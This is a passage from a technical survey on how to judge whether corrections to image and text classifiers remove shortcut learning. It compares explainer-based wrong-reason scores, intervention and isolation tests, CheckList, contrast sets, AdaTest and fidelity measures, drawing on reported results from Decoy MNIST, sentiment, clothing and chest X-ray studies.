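A network can overfit to an explainer, just as it can to training data. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) examined this on Decoy MNIST in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (XIL is explanatory interactive learning, in which people correct models through the models' explanations). They added a fourth explainer, integrated gradients, which adds up the input gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a blank image, to the real image. The last four columns are wrong-reason scores, and all figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

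| Correction | Test accuracy | Input gradients | Integrated gradients | GradCAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9 | 23.1 | 41.3 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| GradCAM penalty | 97.4 | 11.9 | 21.0 | 1.5 | 33.3 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 7.3 | 19.0 | 14.7 | 36.9 |
| Three penalties combined | 98.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 27.9 |

After the input-gradient penalty, the score is 0.0% under input gradients, 13.3% under GradCAM and 32.1% under LIME. The GradCAM penalty also gives its lowest score under its own explainer. A developer who used input gradients for both training and judging would therefore report that the shortcut had vanished from the explanations, while LIME still highlighted about a third of the square. The penalty did lower the score under LIME too, from 59.8% to 32.1%.

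A low score under the training explainer is weak evidence that the network has stopped using the square. Training pushes that score down, and it may have done so by finding parameters that make this one explanation look right while the network still uses the square. Training does not directly push down the score under an explainer it did not use, so at least one explainer used to judge a correction must be one that the developer did not use in training. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting likewise conclude that the training explainer's score alone is not a suitable indicator of whether a network relies on a shortcut.

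The explainer used for judging should also work differently from the one used in training. Integrated gradients was not used in the input-gradient penalty, but its score also fell from 41.3% to 0.0%, because it is computed from the same gradients. Dembinsky and colleagues found the same pattern across six explainers when they trained networks on input gradients. The improvement in plausibility carried over to integrated gradients and to SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image. The improvement was weaker and less consistent for LIME and two other explainers that hide parts of the input and record how the output changes. For a correction that penalises input gradients, one of these three is a better check than another gradient method.

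### Training on several explainers

If a network can overfit to one explainer, a natural remedy is to train on several. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting added up the explanation penalties, each with its own weight $\lambda_i$:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \sum_i \lambda_i L_i^{\text{expl}}$$

Here $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction loss and $L_i^{\text{expl}}$ is the penalty computed with explainer $i$. The last row of the table combines input gradients, GradCAM and the second-derivative penalty (RBR). Its score under GradCAM is 3.5%, down from 13.3% with the input-gradient penalty alone, and accuracy is about the same.

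Most of this gain comes from an explainer that is now part of the training. The score under LIME, the only explainer still independent of the training, fell from 32.1% to 27.9%. When training combined only input gradients and second derivatives, GradCAM was also independent, and its score fell from 13.3% to 11.8%, which is less than the standard deviation between runs. Training on more explainers made the explanations more consistent but gave little additional evidence that the network relies less on the square. It also left fewer explainers for testing the result independently.

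The extra penalties also slow training. In the earlier comparison by Friedrich and colleagues, a training run on Decoy MNIST took 96 seconds without a correction, 291 with the GradCAM penalty, 492 with the input-gradient penalty and 1,009 with the second-derivative penalty.

### Fragile attributions

An input gradient describes the model only at one point, and it can be almost zero there even though the model depends heavily on the feature. Let $s$ be the shade of a square, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and suppose that every training image has a square that is either pure black or pure white. An invented network computes the log-odds of one of two classes (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) as

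$$z(s) = 5\tanh\big(10(s - 0.5)\big)$$

This curve is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. At $s = 0$ and $s = 1$ its slope is about 0.009, whereas a straight line between the same end points would have a slope of 10. The explanation penalty would be close to zero on every training image, and input gradients would show almost no sensitivity to the square, even though repainting it from black to white raises the probability of the class from 0.7% to 99.3%.

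Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, call an input gradient fragile if it can change a lot when the input changes a little. Their remedy is to penalise the largest gradient in a whole neighbourhood of each training image:

$$\lambda \max_{\lVert \xi \rVert < \epsilon} \big\lVert m \circ \nabla_x f\big(x + m \circ \xi\big) \big\rVert$$

The mask $m$ is 1 where a person has marked the input $x$ as irrelevant, $f$ is the model's output, and $\nabla_x f$ is the gradient of that output with respect to the input. The change $\xi$ affects only the marked part, and $\epsilon$ limits its size. In the invented network, a limit of 0.1 would still be too small to reveal the problem, because the steepest slope within that distance of black or white is about 0.07. A limit just above 0.5 would include the middle of the curve, where the slope is 50.

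Finding the true maximum is infeasible for a deep network, so Ghitu and colleagues tried three approximations. One samples random changes and keeps the worst, and another searches for a bad change by following gradients. Both can miss the true maximum. The third uses interval arithmetic to compute an upper bound on it, so a small result is a guarantee. They compared worst-group accuracy, in percent:

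| Correction | Decoy MNIST | ISIC skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 51.7 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 85.4 | 63.0 |
| Neighbourhood penalty, random samples | 88.9 | 78.2 |
| Neighbourhood penalty, gradient search | 89.5 | 66.7 |
| Neighbourhood penalty, upper bound | 94.7 | 71.5 |

All three versions beat the ordinary penalty on both datasets. On the skin lesion dataset, the upper-bound version's results had a standard deviation of 9.2 points, so the ranking of the three versions there is uncertain.

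It is also unclear whether less fragile gradients explain the gains. Ghitu and colleagues divided the fragility of the gradients in the marked region by their fragility in the rest of the image. On Decoy MNIST, this ratio was 1.50 without a correction, 0.57 with the ordinary penalty and 0.02 with the upper-bound version, which fits their account. On the skin lesions, the new penalties improved worst-group accuracy over the ordinary penalty without lowering the ratio, which was 0.93 without a correction, 0.84 with the ordinary penalty and between 0.84 and 0.89 with the new versions. Ghitu and colleagues note that the masks for these images are noisy and incomplete, and that the ordinary penalty had also made the network insensitive to the relevant regions.

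### Shortcuts that explanations miss or invent

The wrong-reason score requires someone to know what the shortcut is and where it appears in the image. For a shortcut such as a sepia tint, the mask would have to cover the whole image, so the score would be the share of all pixels above the threshold. Even with a precise mask, a low score is evidence only about the marked region. Friedrich and colleagues caution that a model can avoid a known wrong reason without using the right one, and in ISIC19 they found signs of a second shortcut that nobody had marked.

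Explainers can also miss a shortcut that the model uses. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background as a shortcut in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They confirmed that a network used the shortcut by adding it to images and checking that the predictions switched to the matching class more than 85% of the time. Four gradient-based explainers highlighted the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them on images that contained them, but none reliably revealed the blur. A correction could therefore leave a blur shortcut intact while every attribution looked plausible.

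They also trained networks that did not use the tag, confirmed this in the same way, and showed them images with the tag added. The explainers still tended to highlight the tag. The researchers compared each attribution with an ideal map that marks only the tag. They used a visual similarity index on which identical images score 1 and two random images score far below 0.1. For input gradients on the dog photographs, the similarity was 0.71 for the network that used the tag and 0.76 for the network that did not.

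False alarms of this kind make the scores on Decoy MNIST harder to interpret. After the input-gradient penalty, the score of 32.1% under LIME could mean that the network still uses the square a little, or that LIME highlights the square for any network. A network trained on images without squares could not have learned the shortcut, so its score would provide a baseline. Friedrich and colleagues report that network's accuracy but not its wrong-reason score. Without the baseline, an evaluator can tell that a correction lowered the score, but not how much of the remaining score is due to a fault in the model.

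People do not necessarily make up for these weaknesses. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the network that relied on a shortcut a median rating of 3, even when the researchers had told them about possible shortcuts. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) suggests that some explainers may detect unknown shortcuts. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) considers many popular explainers poor guides to a model's behaviour, and instead uses additional test sets to check what its models learned.

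## How can a change in the model's behaviour be tested directly?

In an intervention test, the evaluator changes one cue in the input and observes whether the prediction changes. The test doesn't rely on an explainer, which can highlight a shortcut that the model ignores or miss one that it uses. Adebayo and colleagues used such a test to confirm which of their networks relied on the planted tag.

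### Changing one cue in an image

The evaluator first chooses the cue that the correction was about, and then an edit that alters this cue but leaves the correct label as it was. The next step is to apply the edit to many inputs and run the model on both versions of each. The prediction-change rate is the share of pairs in which the two predictions differ:

$$\text{prediction-change rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}(x_i') \neq \hat{y}(x_i)\big]$$

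Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $x_i$ is an original input, $x_i'$ is its edited version, and $\hat{y}(x)$ is the class that the model predicts for $x$. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The evaluator computes the rate on the same pairs before and after the correction. If the cue is a shortcut, the rate should fall.

Suppose a developer has corrected a cat-and-dog classifier that relied partly on the background. An evaluator takes 200 photographs of dogs on grass, cuts out each dog and pastes it into a picture of a living room. The uncorrected model changes its prediction for 150 of the photographs (75%), and the corrected model does so for 14 (7%).

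Some of those 14 changes may come from the editing, because a pasted dog has sharp edges and the wrong lighting. To check, the evaluator can paste the same dogs onto a different lawn. If the corrected model then changes 10 predictions (5%), the living room background accounts for little of the 7%. With only 200 photographs, the difference of two percentage points could easily be due to chance.

The rate of changed predictions can also be low for a model that is inaccurate or still depends on the background. A model that predicts "dog" for every picture never changes its prediction, so the evaluator should report accuracy on the edited pictures too. A prediction can also stay the same when editing the background lowers the model's probability for "dog" from 99% to 55%. The average change in probability would show this dependence.

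Whether an edit changes the correct label depends on the task. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out, putting a landbird in front of water does not make it a waterbird, but the same edit would change the correct label in a task about habitats.

### Changing one cue in a text

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran intervention tests on commercial sentiment classifiers. They took tweets addressed to airlines and swapped the names of people or places, such as Sharon for Erin or San Jose for Denver. A complaint about a flight remains a complaint after either swap, so the prediction should not change. They counted a failure only if the prediction changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1, which leaves out cases where the model was almost undecided.

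Google's model failed on 15.1% of the name swaps and 20.8% of the place swaps. Amazon's failed on 9.1% and 14.8%, and Microsoft's on 2.4% and 7.0%. Adding a random web link or user name to the tweet changed 24.8% of the Amazon model's predictions. These figures are for the 2019 models. The tweets had no sentiment labels, and the test needed none because it compares two predictions.

This test requires a model that used the cue before the correction. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, planted a cue in a set of film reviews by removing every negative sentence that contained the word "movie". The trained model's accuracy on test sentences with that word was 47.5%, about the same as guessing, so it had learned the shortcut. Fewer than 3.3% of the sentences were affected, so even a fall from 100% to 47.5% on them would lower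 overall accuracy by less than two points. After a correction, an evaluator could replace "movie" with "film" and compute the prediction-change rate.

Idahl and colleagues chose this cue because it leaves every sentence grammatical. In an older version of the dataset, other researchers had inserted the word "text" at a random place in positive sentences and "video" in negative ones. Readers can spot such a cue without any explanation, and it is unlikely to appear in real reviews.

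### Showing only the evidence or only the shortcut

An isolation test removes everything from the input except one kind of information. Dembinsky and colleagues built such tests for images of clothing pasted onto photographs. Their evidence-only images keep the item of clothing and fill the rest with the dataset's average background. For a model that may rely on a coloured patch, the shortcut-only images show just the patch on that background. The patch always indicates the correct class in these images, so a model that relies on it completely can score 100%.

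The foreground preference is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\Phi = A_{\text{evidence}} - A_{\text{shortcut}}$$

The value is positive if the model does better with the real evidence alone, and negative if it does better with the shortcut alone. The figures below are for an invented model with ten classes, so guessing gives 10% accuracy.

| Model | Evidence-only accuracy | Shortcut-only accuracy | Foreground preference |
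|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 45% | 85% | −40 points |
| After correction A | 75% | 30% | +45 points |
| After correction B | 40% | 10% | +30 points |

Correction A raises the preference by 85 points, and the model recognises more clothing and relies less on the patch. Correction B raises it by 70 points entirely because the model ignores the patch, since it recognises slightly less clothing than before. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore interpret the preference alongside the two accuracies. In their benchmark, the preference rose most reliably when the shortcut could be separated from the object.

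The masked images are unlike any the model will be used on, so if it scores badly on the evidence-only images, it may be unable to recognise the clothing, or the blank surroundings may have caused the errors. Masking can also leave information behind, since a shirt-shaped hole still shows the shirt's outline. Dembinsky and colleagues dealt with this problem in one of their training methods by covering the object with a circle.

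Another of their methods trains the network on clothing placed on the average background, which is also how they make the evidence-only test images. Part of this network's higher evidence-only accuracy may therefore come from having been trained on that background. An evaluator could check this by filling the background differently, for example with blurred or randomly chosen photographs. They also measured accuracy on complete images with random shortcuts, which does not favour this method in the same way.

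### CheckList

A single intervention test covers one cue. To test language models more systematically, Ribeiro and colleagues borrowed behavioural testing from software engineering, where testers compare a program's outputs with the expected ones without looking at its code. In their method, CheckList, the tester lists the abilities that a task requires, such as handling negation or names, and writes up to three types of test for each. The failure rates in the table are for Google's sentiment model.

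| Test type | What it checks | Example | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Simple inputs with a known answer | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" is not negative | 90.4% |
| Invariance | An edit that should not change the prediction | Replace one place name with another | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | An edit that should move the prediction one way, or at least not the other way | Adding "You are lame" should not make the sentiment more positive | 34.6% |

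After a correction, invariance tests check whether the model now ignores what the person called irrelevant, and the other two types check whether it still responds to what matters. Testers can produce hundreds of examples from one sentence pattern by filling its gaps from word lists.

These tests revealed faults that benchmark accuracy had hidden. After training on a standard set of film reviews, BERT correctly classified 91.5% of held-back sentences containing a negation. But it failed 74.0% of tests in which neutral words separate the negation from the praise, such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great".

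In a user study, 18 people with experience in language processing spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without CheckList wrote 5.8 tests on average and found 2.2 bugs that they considered worth fixing. Those given its list of abilities and sentence patterns wrote an average of 13.5 tests and found 6.2 such bugs. The participants rated the bugs themselves, but a new user who had written none of the tests gave nearly identical ratings overall.

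Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. The commercial models correctly treated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues conclude only that the models were not unfair enough to fail such simple tests.

### Contrast sets

A correction can make a model ignore too much of its input. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) describes a test for this. Experts make small edits to a test input that usually change its correct label. In a negative film review, for instance, they changed the few phrases that made it negative and left the topic and style alone. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on the set if it labels them all correctly.

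The researchers made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model on each. BERT's accuracy on film reviews was 93.8% on the original test set and 84.2% on the edited reviews, and it was consistent on 77.8% of the sets. In a reading task that requires arithmetic, another model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2. To check whether the edited inputs were harder, some of the researchers answered examples that others had written. They scored 94.3% on the film reviews before the edits and 93.9% after them. But their score fell by 6.8 points on one of the other three datasets they checked, so part of a model's drop there may reflect harder questions.

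Most edits took one to three minutes. The experts did not look at a model's answers while editing, because this would have biased the tests towards that model's faults. Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets can show that a model is wrong near an example but cannot confirm that it is right, since nobody can write every possible variation.

### AdaTest

CheckList and contrast sets depend on people to imagine the faults. In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) gave part of this work to GPT-3, a large language model. In their system, AdaTest, a person starts with a few tests on a topic and GPT-3 generates many similar ones. The system runs them on the model being tested and shows the person those that come closest to failing. The person keeps the valid ones, which become examples for the next round of suggestions. Then the developer trains the model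 on the failed tests and the search starts again.

A second search for faults matters because the first repair often creates a new shortcut. One sentiment model wrongly labelled neutral statements about immigration as negative. After training on the failed tests, it often labelled any statement about immigration as neutral, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". This fault was found and fixed in a further round of testing and training.

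Ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. Twenty-four people without a technical background found about ten times as many with AdaTest as when they wrote tests by hand, although some of that gain may have come from practice, since they always used AdaTest second.

Ribeiro and Lundberg also compared the repairs. They took a model that detects duplicate questions and trained it on data for six topics where it was faulty, using either CheckList patterns or several rounds of AdaTest to produce the data. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

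| Model | Ordinary validation data | PAWS, a harder set of sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 91.9 | 44.4 |
| Corrected with CheckList data | 91.0 | 32.9 |
| Corrected with AdaTest data | 91.1 | 53.8 |

The two corrections produce nearly the same ordinary accuracy, but their scores on PAWS differ by 20.9 points. On the CheckList suite, the AdaTest correction lowered the error rate on 11 topics from above 20% to below it, and no topic moved the other way.

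The AdaTest rounds stopped when new failures became hard to find, but how hard they are to find depends on how the testers search. Khani and Ribeiro (2023), in *Collaborative Development of NLP models*, searched differently for failures in six concepts that AdaTest had supposedly fixed. They trained a small model on each concept alone and had GPT-3 generate sentences on which the small model and the main model disagreed. This quickly revealed about five more kinds of bug per concept.

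Researchers have since used similar methods on other systems. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) retrieves images similar to those a vision model has failed on, then repairs the model by training it on the failures. *AdaT²* (2026) tests conversational customer-service agents for an airline, a retailer, a telecoms company and a bank. It aims to test both sides of explicit boundaries. For example, if an airline refunded tickets cancelled within 24 hours, one test could ask for a refund just before the limit and another just after it. An agent's conversation has no single correct label to compare with, so the evaluation also examines how reliable the pass and fail verdicts are.

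The evaluation of *AdaT²* also checks the tests themselves, by planting faults in the airline and retail agents' policies and counting how many the tests detect. Someone judging a correction could check their own tests by training a model with the shortcut deliberately left in. If that model also passes, then passing the tests is little evidence that the correction removed the shortcut.

### Edits that change the right answer

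An invariance test assumes that an edit leaves the correct label unchanged, but a careless edit can change it. Swapping place names is usually harmless in a tweet about a flight. But in "our hotel room felt like Siberia", replacing Siberia with Hawaii turns a complaint into praise, and a good model should change its prediction. If 4% of the edits change the correct label, a perfect model will change 4% of its predictions.

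People can find such cases by labelling a sample of edited inputs without seeing the originals. The evaluator can then drop the pairs with different labels or move them to a contrast set. Dropping only the pairs on which the corrected model failed would bias the result in its favour.

### Keeping some tests out of the repair

Once a developer has trained a model on a test, passing it shows little more than that the training worked. Ribeiro and Lundberg write that adding tests to the training data "invalidates" them for testing, and they list the ease of creating new ones as an advantage of AdaTest. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (2023) found that training on a test suite greatly improved results on the kinds of test the model had seen, but results on other kinds and on ordinary data could get worse. Some models learned to pass the tests in a way that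 ruined their performance on ordinary data.

Testing a model on new examples from the person who corrected it can overstate the improvement. Khani and Ribeiro simulated a person who wanted to teach a model the sentiment of product reviews mentioning "battery life" or "my skin", but whose examples were all positive about batteries and all negative about skin. Training on these examples raised the model's accuracy on further reviews with the same bias from 86.7% to 98.6%, but its accuracy on all reviews with either phrase went from 82.6% to 80.7%, a change within the variation between runs.

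Splitting a test suite at random has a similar weakness. If one sentence pattern produces 500 examples, a random split puts near copies in both the training and test data. The evaluator should instead keep whole groups of tests out of the repair. *Checking HateCheck* (2022) does this with a test suite for hate speech detectors. It trains BERT on part of the suite, then tests it on types of test, broader classes of test, and identity groups that were left out of the training data.

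For a correction meant to stop a sentiment model from reacting to people's names, an evaluator could hold out tests at four levels:

| New in the held-out tests | Example | Fault that a failure would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Names that the repair did not use | The model has memorised particular names |
| Sentence pattern | The name comes at the end instead of the start | The repair works only in familiar sentences |
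| Cue type | Places or pronouns instead of names | The model still reacts to other irrelevant details |
| Author | Tests by someone who did not see the repair data | The repairer overlooked part of the problem |

It helps to have someone new write the tests, because people tend to overlook the same things when they test a model as when they repair it. One team in the AdaTest study had used CheckList to verify that a model for finding tasks in emails treated all names alike. They had not thought of pronouns, and the model failed when "Karen will implement the feature" became "I will implement the feature". The test writer should also know the people or situations that the tests are about. Ribeiro and Lundberg asked progressives and conservatives to write comments they would find appropriate to post. Other raters accepted the comments about twice as often when the writers expressed their own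 political views as when they imitated the other side.

The new author should write the tests without first checking which ones the old model fails. If the tests include only known failures of the old model, it scores 0%, and almost any retrained model will look better. Retraining alone would probably remove some of the failures, because a new random seed is enough to change some of a model's answers. Tests chosen independently of both models can show failures that the correction introduced as well as those it removed.

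## What follows when accuracy, explanations and behaviour disagree?

A correction can succeed on one kind of test and fail on another. On the skin lesions, the input-gradient penalty halved one wrong-reason score without raising accuracy. On Decoy MNIST, HINT raised accuracy, but its wrong-reason score also went up. To interpret such results, an evaluator needs to know whether the explanations describe the model correctly.

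### Plausibility and fidelity

An explanation can look right to a person (plausibility) without reporting what drives the prediction (fidelity, which many researchers call faithfulness). If a clothing classifier relies on a coloured patch, a map that highlights the patch has high fidelity and low plausibility. A map that highlights the shirt is more plausible but misrepresents what the classifier relies on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. After a correction, such an explanation would hide the fault the person tried to remove.

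Fidelity measures hide the parts of the input that an explanation ranks as important and record how the model responds, so they don't need a rationale mask. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) explains why agreement with people cannot replace this. If a network recognises a car partly by the road under it, a map that correctly highlights the road scores lower when compared with a box that someone drew around the car.

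Deletion and insertion are two measures of how well an attribution map identifies the pixels that matter to a model's prediction. Deletion removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and plots the probability of the predicted class against the share of pixels removed. If the map ranks the important pixels highest, the probability drops quickly and the area under the curve is small. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

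*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets, introduced a similar pair of measures for highlighted words. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence when the highlighted part is missing, and sufficiency is the fall when only the highlighted part remains:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus e)_{\hat{y}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(e)_{\hat{y}}$$

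Here $f(x)_{\hat{y}}$ is the probability the model assigns to its predicted class $\hat{y}$ for the input $x$, $e$ is the highlighted part of the input, and $x \setminus e$ is the rest. A faithful explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

Suppose the clothing classifier gives "shirt" a probability of 0.90. Covering the patch lowers the probability to 0.20, and covering the shirt lowers it to 0.80. The rest of the picture is blank.

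| Map highlights | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 | Low |
| The shirt | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 | High |

Both measures identify the patch map as the accurate one, but that doesn't mean the model is good. Fidelity is a property of the explanation, so a model that relies entirely on a shortcut can have perfectly faithful explanations.

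The scores also depend on how the evaluator hides pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues note that if the restored pixels form an oval on a plain canvas, the classifier may label the image a balloon, so they used a blurred canvas for insertion. For deletion, they painted the pixels a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, found a more serious weakness. On a set of film reviews, they raised the comprehensiveness of one type of explanation from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the model's predictions or explanations on the original reviews. Even the score for randomly highlighted words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 of LIME, the best ordinary explainer in the comparison. The researchers inflated the scores deliberately, and a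 developer is unlikely to do the same by accident. But fidelity scores still depend on how the model treats texts with most of their words missing, which are unlike anything it will process in use.

### A benchmark that measures all three

Dembinsky and colleagues designed their benchmark to show whether the different kinds of evidence agree. Each image shows an item from Fashion-MNIST, resized, rotated and placed at random on a photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The network has to name the item, and the rationale mask is the item's exact shape. There are three versions of the shortcut:

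- a coloured square in the upper left corner
- a background category that goes with the item, such as ships behind shirts
- a colour tint over the whole image

In the training data, the shortcut matches the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of images. In the shortcut-free test set it matches in 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. Each dataset has 20,000 training images and 5,000 images in each test set. Dembinsky and colleagues trained two networks on these datasets. ResNet18 is a convolutional network trained from scratch, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The results below are for ResNet18. The transformer showed the same overall pattern, though it started from a stronger position and had less room to improve.

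They compared four ways of using the mask. Each adds a term to the prediction loss, weighted by $\lambda$. The table gives each a descriptive name, with the researchers' name in brackets, because their "Sufficiency" is a training method, not the fidelity measure.

| Method | Added term | What the network learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Object-only training (Sufficiency) | $\text{CE}(f(x_e), y)$ | Name the item when the rest of the image is blank |
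| Object-removed training (Uncertainty) | $\text{KL}(U \,\Vert\, f(x_u))$ | Give all classes equal probability when the item is hidden |
| Outside penalty (Invariance) | $\lVert \xi \circ (1 - E) \rVert_1$ | Keep attribution off everything except the item |
| Map alignment (Alignment) | $1 - \cos(\xi, E)$ | Produce an attribution map that matches the mask |

CE is the usual prediction loss, $x_e$ is the image with only the item visible, and $x_u$ is the image with the item covered. KL measures how far the model's probabilities are from the uniform distribution $U$. The attribution map $\xi$ is computed from input gradients, and $E$ is the mask. The first two methods augment the training data with altered images, while the outside penalty and map alignment act on the attributions.

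The evaluation measured accuracy on the shortcut-free test set, foreground preference, plausibility and fidelity. Data augmentation raised shortcut-free accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. The two methods that act on attributions raised it by at most 1.6 points, but they increased Importance Mass, the share of attribution on the item, by up to 14 points. Someone who judged the methods by their heat maps would have preferred the two that improved accuracy less.

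Object-only training accounts for most of the accuracy gain. It helped most against the square and against backgrounds that strongly matched the item, because blanking out the surroundings removes both cues. It helped less against the tint, which also colours the item. Object-removed training rarely helped. Where the shortcut was weak or absent, no method improved accuracy much, because there was little to correct. Several gains came with lower accuracy on the ordinary test set, as expected when a network stops using a useful shortcut.

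Foreground preference mostly agreed with accuracy. Without a correction, networks trained with the square did better on the square alone than on the item alone, even when the square was right in only half of the training images. Object-only training shifted their preference furthest towards the item. Object-removed training sometimes reduced accuracy on the square alone, but often reduced accuracy on the item too.

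### Lower fidelity after a better correction

For fidelity, Dembinsky and colleagues removed pixels in two orders, once from the highest attribution down and once from the lowest up. After each step they checked whether the prediction was still the same. The score is

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i} w_i\,(L_i - M_i), \qquad w_i = \Big(1 - \frac{i-1}{n}\Big)^3$$

where $n$ is the number of steps and $M_i$ is 1 if the prediction survives step $i$ with the most relevant pixels going first, and 0 otherwise. $L_i$ is the same for the least relevant pixels. A good map makes $M_i$ drop to 0 early while $L_i$ stays at 1. The weight $w_i$ is larger for earlier steps. With 20 steps, the first counts in full and the eleventh counts for an eighth.

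Object-only training often lowered fidelity. When backgrounds matched the item in 95% of training images, this training improved both accuracy and foreground preference, but fidelity fell under all six explainers. Fidelity also fell when the researchers combined all four methods against a square that matched the item in 95% of images, even though accuracy rose, the network relied more on the item and less on the square, and the maps moved onto the item.

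Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps moved further towards the item than the network's behaviour did. If so, the maps would not show the network's remaining sensitivity to the square. Alternatively, the uncorrected network may have been easier to explain. Covering one small square may be enough to change its prediction, so a map that ranks the square first gets a high score. A network that recognises a coat by its whole outline may keep its prediction through several steps of covering, however accurate the map is. This explanation fits the square better than the background, which takes up much more of the image. In either case, the drop in fidelity is a reason to trust the new maps less, but it does not cancel the improvement in behaviour.

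The benchmark is limited because its shortcuts are synthetic, its images are small and simple, and every mask is exact. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of how the researchers chose $\lambda$. According to the main text, they used accuracy on the shortcut-free test set, where they also report the gains, but according to an appendix, they used validation data. If they used the test set, the reported gains are probably too high. Even if none of the five values of $\lambda$ they tried had any real effect, and chance moved each result by a standard deviation of one point, the best of the five would appear to gain about 1.2 points. This matters more for the 1.6-point gain than for the 4.8-point one, so the difference between the two kinds of method would probably remain.

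### Chest X-rays: better maps without better diagnoses

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) had already found, in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, that explanations and accuracy can disagree in medical imaging. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two hospital collections. In the training data, 90% of the ill patients came from one collection, and in the test data 90% came from the other. A network that had learned to recognise the hospital would therefore do badly on the test. In another task, detecting pneumonia, they reversed the link between illness and the angle of the X-ray in the same way.

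The researchers compared ordinary training with five methods that use a mask. Masked training uses only images with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. ActDiff uses complete images but penalises any difference between the network's internal responses to an image and to its shuffled copy. The adversarial method is also meant to reduce this difference, but uses a second network trained to tell the two responses apart. GradMask and the input-gradient penalty penalise gradients outside the mask.

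The table gives averages over ten runs. AUC is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, so random guessing would give 0.50. IoU measures the overlap between the mask and the input-gradient map.

| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, IoU | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
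| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

On the heart task, masked training had the highest AUC, but its maps were no better than those from ordinary training. On pneumonia, ActDiff performed best, although its maps overlapped slightly less with the mask. GradMask had the best pneumonia maps, but its AUC was 0.49, which is close to chance. That is still an improvement on 0.20, because a score far below chance means that the reversed shortcut was misleading the network. GradMask seems to have stopped the network from relying on the X-ray angle without teaching it to recognise pneumonia.

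Maps can also improve when there is nothing to correct. In a version of the heart data without the hospital shortcut, GradMask raised the IoU from 0.48 to 0.55, while the AUC was 0.93 before and 0.94 after.

The results for the input-gradient penalty are weak evidence about the method, because the penalty was almost switched off on both tasks. An automatic search chose its weight from a range between 0.0001 and 10, and picked the smallest value each time.

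Viviano and colleagues found a strong link between attribution maps and accuracy on synthetic images, where the shortcut was a small box in a corner. In X-rays, differences between hospitals or angles can also appear inside the mask, and none of these methods discourages the network from using them there. A network can also learn a pattern inside the mask and then respond to something similar outside it. The researchers therefore doubt that attribution maps can be used to diagnose poor generalisation, though they caution that they tested only small medical datasets with large shifts.

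Their results also depended on tuning with validation images in which the shortcut was reversed. When the validation set had the same bias as the training set, they could not tune the penalty and fixed its weight at 1. ActDiff then had an AUC of 0.83 on the pneumonia validation images and 0.33 on the test images.

### VisFIS: when plausibility does predict accuracy

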